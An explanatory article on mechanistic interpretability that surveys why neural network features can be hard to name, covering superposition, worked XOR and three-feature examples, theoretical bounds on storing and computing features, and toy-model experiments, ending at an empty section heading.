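# Why neural network features can be hard to name when the circuit is understood

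## What a circuit, a feature and a name for a feature are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the inner workings of trained neural networks. Its researchers want to know which steps turn an input into an output and what the quantities in those steps stand for. They often find one answer without the other. For some small networks, they can write down the algorithm connection by connection and predict the output for every input, but still have no words for the parts.

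The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons, so several share each neuron. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for the cases that had made it famous, and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the words mean.

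### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples towards values that give better outputs, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. The function is made of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is large. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, says "We understand the math of the trained network exactly". Researchers lack an account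 of why that math produces the network's behaviour.

A layer of 500 neurons gives 500 numbers for each input, which form a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a fixed way of combining neurons, such as 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2, and like a neuron it gives one number per input. A basis is a set of directions sufficient to describe every point. The neurons form one of infinitely many bases, but they are special in layers with a function like ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls such a basis privileged. If no operation singles out the axes, one could rotate them all without changing what the network computes.

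Both situations occur in a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one block of the model computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the residual stream on arrival. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, and it is the part that contains the neurons, usually many more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. The residual stream has no privileged basis; the MLP layer does.

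An MLP neuron fires in response to something in the residual stream. It then adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, only one of which has gone through the nonlinear function. The activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a negative activation subtracts the vector.

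### Understanding a circuit and naming a feature

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of a network, that features correspond to directions, and that weights connect features into circuits. They labelled these claims as speculative, and much later work either builds on them or attacks them. A circuit in this sense is a set of parts of the network, and the connections between them, that together do an identifiable job.

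Someone who understands a circuit can calculate its output for a given input from its parts. They can also predict what will happen when a part is changed, usually by ablation, which means switching the part off. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: cutting the network into components, describing what each component does, and testing the descriptions. It is possible to understand the wiring even when the components are poorly chosen, because the calculation gives the right output however the network is divided, as long as no part is left out.

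Naming is the second of those steps. A name, or description, briefly states in words what makes a component active or what follows when it is. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer a description that covers both, and a neuron in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 shows why. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it contributes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output whether the subject is hacking software or the New Testament, but an automatic description of when it activates does not mention John.

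A description of a neuron is a hypothesis, so it needs a test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions in three ways. They had a model predict from a description whether the neuron would fire on a passage, tried to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, and tried to write new text that would make it fire strongly. A description can pass one test and fail another, because it can be right about when a neuron fires but wrong about how strongly.

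"Feature" has no generally accepted definition, and Sharkey and colleagues list this lack among the field's most significant open questions. Barez and colleagues tie the word to concepts that humans can interpret, although they allow that a network may hold concepts, meaning distinct and reusable units of information, that have no natural human description. Taken strictly, this usage makes a feature without a name a contradiction. A broader usage counts as a feature any property of the input, or any intermediate variable, that the network represents and uses. The question of why some features are hard to name makes sense only under the broader usage.

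### Two circuits for one function

A very small case shows how circuit and name can come apart. The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits x and y, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it, and there is more than one way to wire them. A counting circuit uses

ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1),

and a difference circuit uses

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

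The table gives every activation and both outputs for all four inputs.

| x, y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | Counting circuit | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Difference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

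Both circuits are correct on every input and fully understood, but their parts need different names. In the counting circuit, ReLU(x + y) is "how many bits are on" and ReLU(x + y − 1) is "both bits are on". In the difference circuit, the neurons are "x without y" and "y without x".

The two circuits have different features, rather than the same features under different names. In the difference circuit, both neurons are zero when both bits are off and when both are on, so no combination of the neurons can distinguish those two inputs, and the feature "both bits are on" does not exist there. In the counting circuit, the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 produce identical activations, so the feature "x without y" does not exist. A researcher who knew the algorithm of one circuit and looked for its features in the other would find none of them.

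Ablation also distinguishes the two circuits. Without its "both bits are on" neuron, the counting circuit gives 2 instead of 0 on the input 1, 1 but is still correct on the other three inputs. Without its "x without y" neuron, the difference circuit fails only on 1, 0. The intact circuits also differ in their outputs outside the four legal inputs. At x = y = ½, the counting circuit gives 1 and the difference circuit gives 0.

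The example also shows that a name can be nearly right and still not fit the algorithm. Someone who looked only at when ReLU(x + y) is active might call it "at least one bit is on". That name predicts perfectly when the neuron is active, but not its value. When both bits are on, the neuron outputs 2. If it computed "at least one bit is on", it would output 1, and the circuit would output 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0.

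A network's behavior, then, does not determine what its parts represent. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the available data do not single out one explanation. Reading the weights resolves the problem for XOR, but it is harder to resolve in large networks, where researchers work from samples of inputs and summaries of the weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A plausible name is therefore weak evidence of what a feature represents. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

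Names were easy to find in the XOR example because there were four inputs and the bits already had names, neither of which is true of a language model.

### An observation and one proposed cause

Many neurons do not seem to correspond to one clean feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, although Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be convenient if they did. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Calling a neuron polysemantic or monosemantic involves some judgement because, as Tigges and colleagues note, it depends on what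 one counts as a single concept.

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe. It holds that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature alters the reading of another. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features will then seldom be active together.

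If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they represent several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer with more neurons than features. Lawrence Chan wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) after finding that many researchers and grantmakers treated the two ideas as one. He describes three ways that units can be polysemantic without superposition.

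Even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, the features may lie along directions that span several neurons. Chan gives the example of multiplication. Since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, a natural way to compute a product with ReLU neurons is to approximate the two squares and subtract. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find a neuron that fires when x is large and also when y is large. They might call it polysemantic, though the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has enough neurons to represent each separately. Anyone looking for x or y in the counting circuit would also call its "how many bits are on" neuron polysemantic. Some rotation of the axes recovers the features exactly in such a layer, but no rotation can do so under superposition, because there are more features than axes.

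Features may also not be directions. A network could, for example, encode something in the size of the whole activation vector. Chan cites work on the image classifier InceptionV1 in which merely scaling up one layer's activations changed the meaning that later layers extracted. He doubts that this accounts for much, because methods that assume directions tend to work well.

The remaining possibility is that the network uses a code with no meaningful features. A network that had memorised a long list could number the entries and store the numbers in binary. A neuron for the third binary digit would be on for half of the entries, and those entries would have nothing in common. Chan thinks the known constructions of this kind are too contrived for ordinary training to produce.

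Chan argued that researchers cannot use the number of polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition, and Barez and colleagues repeated the point in 2026. Chan had no example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he believed that superposition caused a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers see.

The location of superposition also matters. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which is narrow and shared by every layer, but not among the MLP neurons. A crowded residual stream would make circuits harder to understand even if every neuron were interpretable. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues (2026) study interference weights, which are computed connections between interpretable parts that exist only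 because the parts share dimensions, and that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's task. These connections make a circuit diagram misleading even when its parts are named correctly.

### The candidate explanations

Missing names have five possible explanations, which are compatible with one another. Different ones may hold in different networks or in different layers of the same network.

- Shared neurons. This is superposition: unrelated features sit on the same neurons because there are too many of them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a learned feature, and whether the original network uses it is a further question.

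- The wrong basis. The features are there, and may not even be crowded, but researchers are reading along the wrong axes. Neurons are the usual suspects, though the charge can also fall on the replacements for them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

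- Unfamiliar variables. The part computes one definite thing for which the observer has no word. Someone who had never heard of body mass index would find that a neuron computing it responds to heavy people and to short people, and might well file it as polysemantic. In a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), the variables turned out to be waves.

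- Growth into adjacent meanings. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. He calls the process recursive generalization. The end points look unrelated, but each step was a small one, so the history of training should reveal a connection that a list of examples hides. Superposition predicts no such path, because it puts things together only on the ground that they do not interfere.

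- Weak methods of description. The neuron has a name and the tools miss it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the inputs which activate a component most strongly can suggest a convincing meaning even for a direction picked arbitrarily, and that the meaning can change with the dataset. Cammarata reports a neuron for the *Titanic* to which his tool assigned "unrelated jobs"; often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, and the tool had looked only at the words before.

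## The theory of storing and computing more features than there are neurons

Shared neurons can explain why features are hard to name only if a layer can represent more features than it has neurons and still keep them distinguishable. This is geometrically possible, but the features interfere with each other by an amount that depends mostly on how many are active at once. Computing new features in such a layer takes many more neurons than storing the same number of existing ones, and researchers disagree about whether trained networks do it.

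### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another. Features on perpendicular directions can be read without interference from each other. The number of almost perpendicular directions, however, grows exponentially with d, and Elhage and colleagues built the superposition hypothesis on this fact.

This is because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Represent each direction by an arrow of length 1. The dot product of two arrows then measures their overlap, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. For random arrows, the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size, and the chance that it exceeds a tolerance ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). N arrows form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the tolerance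 is less than N² exp(−dε²/2). If this is no more than 1, some choice of arrows has no such pair at all. At least

N = exp(dε²/4)

directions therefore fit with no overlap above ε.

In 4,096 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees room for about 28,000 directions, and a tolerance of 0.2 for about 6 × 10¹⁷. The guarantee is weak in spaces with fewer dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees only six directions, even though the 768 axes are all perpendicular to each other and so meet the tolerance.

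A limit from the other side, the Welch bound, says how much overlap is unavoidable. If N arrows share d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

For 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, this comes to 0.035. Random arrows would typically overlap by about as much, 0.036, though the worst of their 128 million pairs would overlap by roughly 0.2. The post *How much superposition is there* concludes that 16,000 features are plenty for a synthetic benchmark of this size, though the benchmark's designers had worried that they were too few to be realistic.

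Small overlaps add up. If feature j has strength fⱼ and direction wⱼ, the layer holds the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and the simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ:

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over every other feature j.

The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference. With k features active, none stronger than 1, and no overlap above ε, the error is at most kε. It is usually smaller, because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel. For random directions in d dimensions, the error is typically about √(k/d). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.05 with ten features active, 0.16 with a hundred and 0.49 with a thousand. With a thousand active, an absent feature often appears to be active at about half strength.

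Guaranteeing a small error for every combination of active features is a stricter requirement than keeping the typical error small. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, for a layer with d dimensions and N features, a fixed linear reading can meet a given tolerance for every set of k active features if d is of the order k² log N, and that nearly this many dimensions are necessary. The required width grows only logarithmically with N, so a layer can store a very large number of features, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width it needs.

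Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, needs fewer dimensions than a linear readout. If the feature directions are suitable, about k log(N/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of N. The method finds the active features by solving an optimization problem for each input. A neuron in the next layer cannot do this, because it only takes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function. The number of dimensions a network needs to read its own features is therefore closer to what a linear readout requires.

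### Three features in two neurons

Three features in two neurons make a case small enough to write out in full. Suppose that a layer has to record whether a text concerns chess, snow or tax, and that it has two neurons, which in this example have no ReLU of their own and can take negative values. Place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

chess = (1, 0), snow = (−½, 0.87), tax = (−½, −0.87),

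where 0.87 stands for √3/2. The dot product of any two is −½. To read a feature, take the dot product of the activations with its direction and apply a ReLU.

| Active | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Chess reading | Snow reading | Tax reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| snow | −½ | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tax | −½ | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| chess, snow | ½ | 0.87 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
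| chess, tax | ½ | −0.87 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| snow, tax | −1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reading is exactly right. With two active, each lowers the other's dot product by ½, so both read as ½. With all three active, the arrows sum to zero, so the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey that uses the same triangle, no method of reading the layer can distinguish those two cases.

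The readings of ½ are due to a limitation of the ReLU, and the information about the features' strengths is still there. As in compressed sensing, knowing that at most two features were active would be enough to recover both strengths exactly, because every point in the plane lies either on one of the three arrows or between only one pair of them.

The triangle has a smaller error than leaving out one feature if the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always at strength 1. A layer that gives two features a neuron each and ignores the third has an expected squared error of p. The triangle's is 1.5p² + 1.5p³, which is smaller when p is below about 0.46. If each feature appeared in one text in a hundred, the triangle's error would be about 66 times smaller.

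We now have a complete account of what the layer's neurons compute. Neuron 1 computes chess − ½ snow − ½ tax, and neuron 2 computes 0.87 × (snow − tax). Both formulas are exact, but neither quantity has a name, because people haven't needed a word for how much more a text is about snow than tax. Neuron 1 points exactly along the chess direction, but its value also depends on snow and tax, which push it below zero. Rotating the triangle changes how the neurons mix the features but can't eliminate the mixing.

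The texts with the highest activations are about chess for neuron 1 and snow for neuron 2. A researcher who started from these examples would probably conclude that both neurons are monosemantic and that the network has no feature for tax, when tax is represented by the negative side of neuron 2.

### One weight and 25 pairs of features

When features share neurons, circuit diagrams become even harder to interpret than single neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues considered two connected neurons that carry five features each. The weight between them contributes to 25 connections between features. If the weight is large and positive, it may be there so that "tax" can excite "income", with the other 24 connections as side effects that other weights have to cancel. We can't tell from the weight alone which connection it is there for.

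We can still calculate the connection between two features, at least if we ignore the nonlinear function. Let the vector s describe how the earlier feature activates the neurons in its layer, let the vector r describe how the later feature is read from the neurons in its layer, and let W be the matrix of weights between the two layers. The connection is then r · (W s), a sum over every pair of neurons that the two features use. But a researcher who has only the neurons does not know s or r.

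When layers hold more features than neurons, training cannot set every connection between features independently. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them, but if each layer holds 5,000 features, there are 25 million connections between features. Many of those connections will be interference weights, which are side effects of the connections that matter.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

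A useful layer has to compute new features as well as store the ones it receives. The standard test case is AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. One ReLU neuron can compute it as ReLU(x + y − 1), as in the counting circuit for XOR. But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would require a layer of 499,500 neurons.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, showed how to manage with far fewer neurons, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, developed the idea. Connect each neuron to a random subset S of the features and give it a constant of −1, so that it computes

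ReLU(Σ fᵢ − 1), summed over the features i in S.

The neuron stays at zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. We can test whether x and y are both active by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If x and y are the only active features, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only x is active, they all output 0.

Other active features cause errors in reading whether x and y are both on. Suppose that each neuron's subset includes each feature with probability q, and that x and some other feature z are on while y is off. A neuron whose subset contains all three will fire, and a fraction q of the neurons averaged for the pair contain z. The reading is therefore about q when it should be 0, and every further active feature adds about q more. With q = 0.05 and 16,000 neurons, about 40 neurons contain any given pair, and all 499,500 pairs can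 be read from the layer. But with eleven features active, the expected error for a pair with one member on reaches 0.5, so the limit is again the number of features active at once.

Each of these neurons activates when at least two features from a particular random set of fifty are present, and activates more strongly when more of them are. Someone who built this circuit would understand it about as well as anyone could, but none of its neurons has a meaning that people would recognise.

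The mathematical results concern very large numbers of features. When each input feature has its own axis and a fixed number are active at once, Shi and colleagues put the required width at no more than order (log N)⁸/ε², where ε is now the permitted error. This bound grows very slowly with N, but with base-2 logarithms (log N)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. If the inputs are in superposition, the required width rises to roughly √N according to Shi and colleagues, or N^(2/3) in a summary by Hänni and colleagues, both ignoring logarithmic factors. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats overlapping inputs and a shortage of neurons to compute with as separate difficulties, though much of the literature calls both "computation in superposition".

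In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024, revised 2026) used a counting argument to find a limit on how far constructions could be improved. If a network design must be able to output M particular ANDs in any order, given suitable weights, then each of the M! orders needs different weights. The weights must therefore carry at least log₂(M!) bits, which is of the order M log M. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million 8-bit weights, enough to fill a square weight matrix about 1,500 neurons wide.

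In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs a width of at least order √(M log M) to compute M features. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close, with a width of order √M log M. Storing the results takes far fewer dimensions, only about log M. So d neurons can store a number of features exponential in d, but they can compute only about d²/log d of them. This is still many more than d, so a network can in principle compute more features than it has neurons.

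The random-subset layer uses even fewer neurons because it computes one fixed thing, all the pairs, and does not have to encode which pairs matter or their order. The limit applies to a design that must accommodate every such choice, and a single well-structured function may need far fewer neurons.

Real networks also have many layers, and errors from one layer enter the next. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni warned that stacking their construction could let errors grow out of control. In the post *Circuits in superposition*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed a way to fit many small networks into one large one. The number that fit depends on their total parameters, not their neurons. A commenter on the post calculated that the noise was tolerable after one layer but grew too much from layer to layer.

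Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq published a different construction in *Circuits in superposition 2* (2025), where each small circuit uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and the main error is a signal that leaks from active circuits into circuits that should be idle. A later model, *Rotations in superposition*, keeps the rule that no two circuits share more than one neuron. Any pair of neurons can therefore belong to only one circuit, so if each circuit occupies s neurons in a layer of d, at most d(d − 1)/(s(s − 1)) circuits fit. For 1,000 neurons and circuits of ten, the maximum is 11,100. This maximum grows with d², like the number of weights.

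Another remedy is to correct the errors. Hänni and colleagues follow each layer of computation with a layer that rounds its results. According to their proof sketch, a network can then imitate a sparse circuit of width n with about n^(2/3)k² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, and twice as many layers. Adler and Shavit's layers restore their outputs exactly, so errors do not accumulate, but the basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs introduces a further factor of order k2ᵏ log N, and for k = 10 the k2ᵏ term alone exceeds 10,000.

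These networks were all designed rather than trained, and a proof that suitable weights exist does not imply that training finds them. *Computation in superposition* describes a handcrafted network that recognises valid pairs of first names and surnames, and reports that a trained network only partly used the same mechanism. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines another small model, in which 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 functions, and traces this apparent ability to an unintended mixing of the inputs.

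Finding a computed feature in a trained network does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. A researcher who trains a probe (a simple model fitted to the activations) and finds "first name is Michael and surname is Jordan" may therefore have found something that was there before training and that no later layer uses. Showing that the network uses the feature requires changing it and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

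### Linsefors's case against superposition in MLP neurons

Linsefors has helped design such constructions, but she doubts that transformers use them in their MLP layers. Her claim, made in November 2026, is about well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a network with spare capacity. She gives four reasons for her doubt.

Her first objection is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The constructions partly support her, since all of them depend on few features being active, and the first attempt to stack whole circuits failed because noise accumulated. Overlap is also more of a problem in the MLP layer than in the residual stream, because the MLP layer is nonlinear. In the residual stream, contributions add up, and a later component can subtract the irrelevant ones. A ReLU neuron that receives 1 from one feature and −1 from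 another outputs 0, and nothing in that output shows that the first feature was present. Still, the constructions with error correction prove that noise makes superposition harder but does not rule it out.

Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. Simple counting supports this. A transformer with 32 layers, each with four times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, has 128 neurons for every residual dimension. Each neuron writes along its own direction, so those directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had one clean meaning. This is a good argument for superposition in the residual stream, but the MLP layers may still need some compression too.

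She thinks correcting the errors is probably not worth the resources it would take, and the formula from Hänni and colleagues allows a rough check. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network needs about 10,000k² neurons per layer to imitate a circuit a million units wide, where k is the number of features active at once. If ten features are active, that comes to a million neurons per layer, so sharing neurons has saved nothing and the network has twice as many layers as the circuit. Ten is not many for a word in ordinary text, which has a language, a topic, a grammatical role and a tone as well as a meaning. But the formula covers only one construction, and training might find a method that needs fewer neurons, so "probably" is about the right level of confidence.

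The last reason is an observation from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's trained weights into components. A method of this kind from the AI company Goodfire yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the components are the parts the network really uses, this is the most direct evidence of the four. But a method that merged several small computations into one component would give the same low count, and no theorem about superposition can rule out such merging.

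Adler and Shavit's counting implies that the number of weights limits how much a network can compute, and sharing neurons does not add weights. A neuron with 1,000 input weights of 8 bits has 8,000 bits available, while 19 bits are enough to pick one pair out of 1,000 features. A neuron that computes only the AND of one pair therefore leaves nearly all of its capacity unused, so sharing neurons helps when the functions are this simple. A neuron that combines hundreds of inputs to detect one complicated thing already uses its weights fully, and giving it a second function would gain little. Whether a network near capacity should share its MLP neurons thus depends on how complicated its useful features are, which we can't derive mathematically.

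Linsefors herself raises the objection that language models know more facts than they have neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a relevant construction in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*. They set the weights of MLP layers by formula, without training, and store F facts using on the order of F log F parameters. This is the best possible rate, by much the same counting argument as for the ANDs, because storing F facts means choosing one of F answers F times, and each choice takes log F bits. At one bit per weight, a layer with 4,000 neurons and 8 million weights would have room for about 400,000 such facts.

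A layer can store a hundred times as many facts as it has neurons because the facts are stored in its weights, which far outnumber its neurons. Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", is a feature, a layer with 400,000 facts and 4,000 neurons is in superposition by definition. If the features are instead Paris, France and being a capital, and the fact is a connection between them, the layer may have no more features than neurons.

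## Experiments with small networks whose true features are known

Mathematically, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, but experiments are needed to show that training makes use of this capacity. Researchers have trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. They can change one condition at a time, such as how rare the features are, and see when neurons start to represent more than one feature each. They have found several causes of this sharing, and only some involve a shortage of neurons.

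### Storing features in too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2022. Their network receives a list x of n feature strengths, compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reproduce the list:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), so x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the compressed layer. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss

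L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs,

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i costs.

In one experiment, the network had five dimensions and 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other 15. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, and when features were rarest, all of them did. A version without the final ReLU represented only the five most important features, however rare the features were.

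The change from dedicated to shared dimensions is abrupt, and two features in one dimension are enough to show why. The network can store only feature 1, or it can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The shared version is exact unless both features are present, and then each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and let the importances be 1 and V. The expected losses are

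V(p/3 − p²/4) for dropping feature 2, and (1 + V)p²/6 for sharing.

When the features are equally important, sharing is better if p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If feature 2 is a tenth as important, sharing is better only if p is below 0.16. At the crossing point, the best arrangement jumps from one set of weights to the other. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found such a jump, which they call a phase change, after the change from ice to water.

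Tom McGrath of Google DeepMind reproduced these results and solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without the constants b. He found one more arrangement, in which both features receive a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign. This can happen when both features are common and important. The network's one unit then stores the sum of the two features. Although the unit responds to both, this isn't superposition, because neither feature can be recovered from the sum.

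### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measured a feature's share of the space by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair ½, and each corner of the chess, snow and tax triangle ⅔. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions. Besides opposite pairs and triangles, the networks contained tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions, ¾ each), pentagons (⅖) and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions, ⅜). These shapes lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered with only a few others. The authors suspected that geometry this tidy was partly a quirk of their model.

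Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and study how a network divides it among features. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the optimum, features that share dimensions all have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that shared level at full capacity, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero capacity.

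They solved this exactly for a network that has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ² with fewer squaring neurons than features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the kurtosis k = E[x⁴]/E[x²]², which is high for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. If k is above 3, features share when

2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ,

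where λ is a threshold that depends on the number of dimensions available. For a feature that is present with probability p and then uniform between −1 and 1, k is 1.8/p. At p = 0.5, only features with importances between 0.77λ and λ share. At p = 0.02 the range starts at 0.022λ, so features that differ 44-fold in importance can share dimensions.

Both models show how features divide up a space, but they don't determine which neuron responds to which feature. This is because the compressed layer of the 2022 model has no ReLU, and the sum of squares that Scherlis and colleagues' network computes stays the same when the axes are rotated.

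### Features that occur together

The features so far were independent of one another, unlike features of real text. Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite ones. When a network represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, there was almost no superposition within each set. Someone who tested that network only on inputs from one set would conclude that it had no superposition. When there was too little room to represent both features of a correlated pair, a and b, the network could merge them into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and discard the difference between them.

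*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used features whose correlations came from real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia collection, excluding words like "the", and each input recorded which of them occurred in a stretch of text. The network had the same form as the 2022 model. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together, and in a network with 1,000 dimensions the months of the year lay on a circle. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" is useful because a text that mentions one is more likely to mention the other. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. Storing all the words separately requires the squared weights to add up to about the number of words, whereas relying on the correlations requires a sum of only about the number of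 dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues' networks show that superposition can put related features together. Related meanings in a neuron are therefore weaker evidence for Cammarata's explanation, in which a neuron grows into adjacent meanings, over superposition. The order in which the neuron acquired its meanings would be better evidence than their similarity.

### A known algorithm in shared neurons

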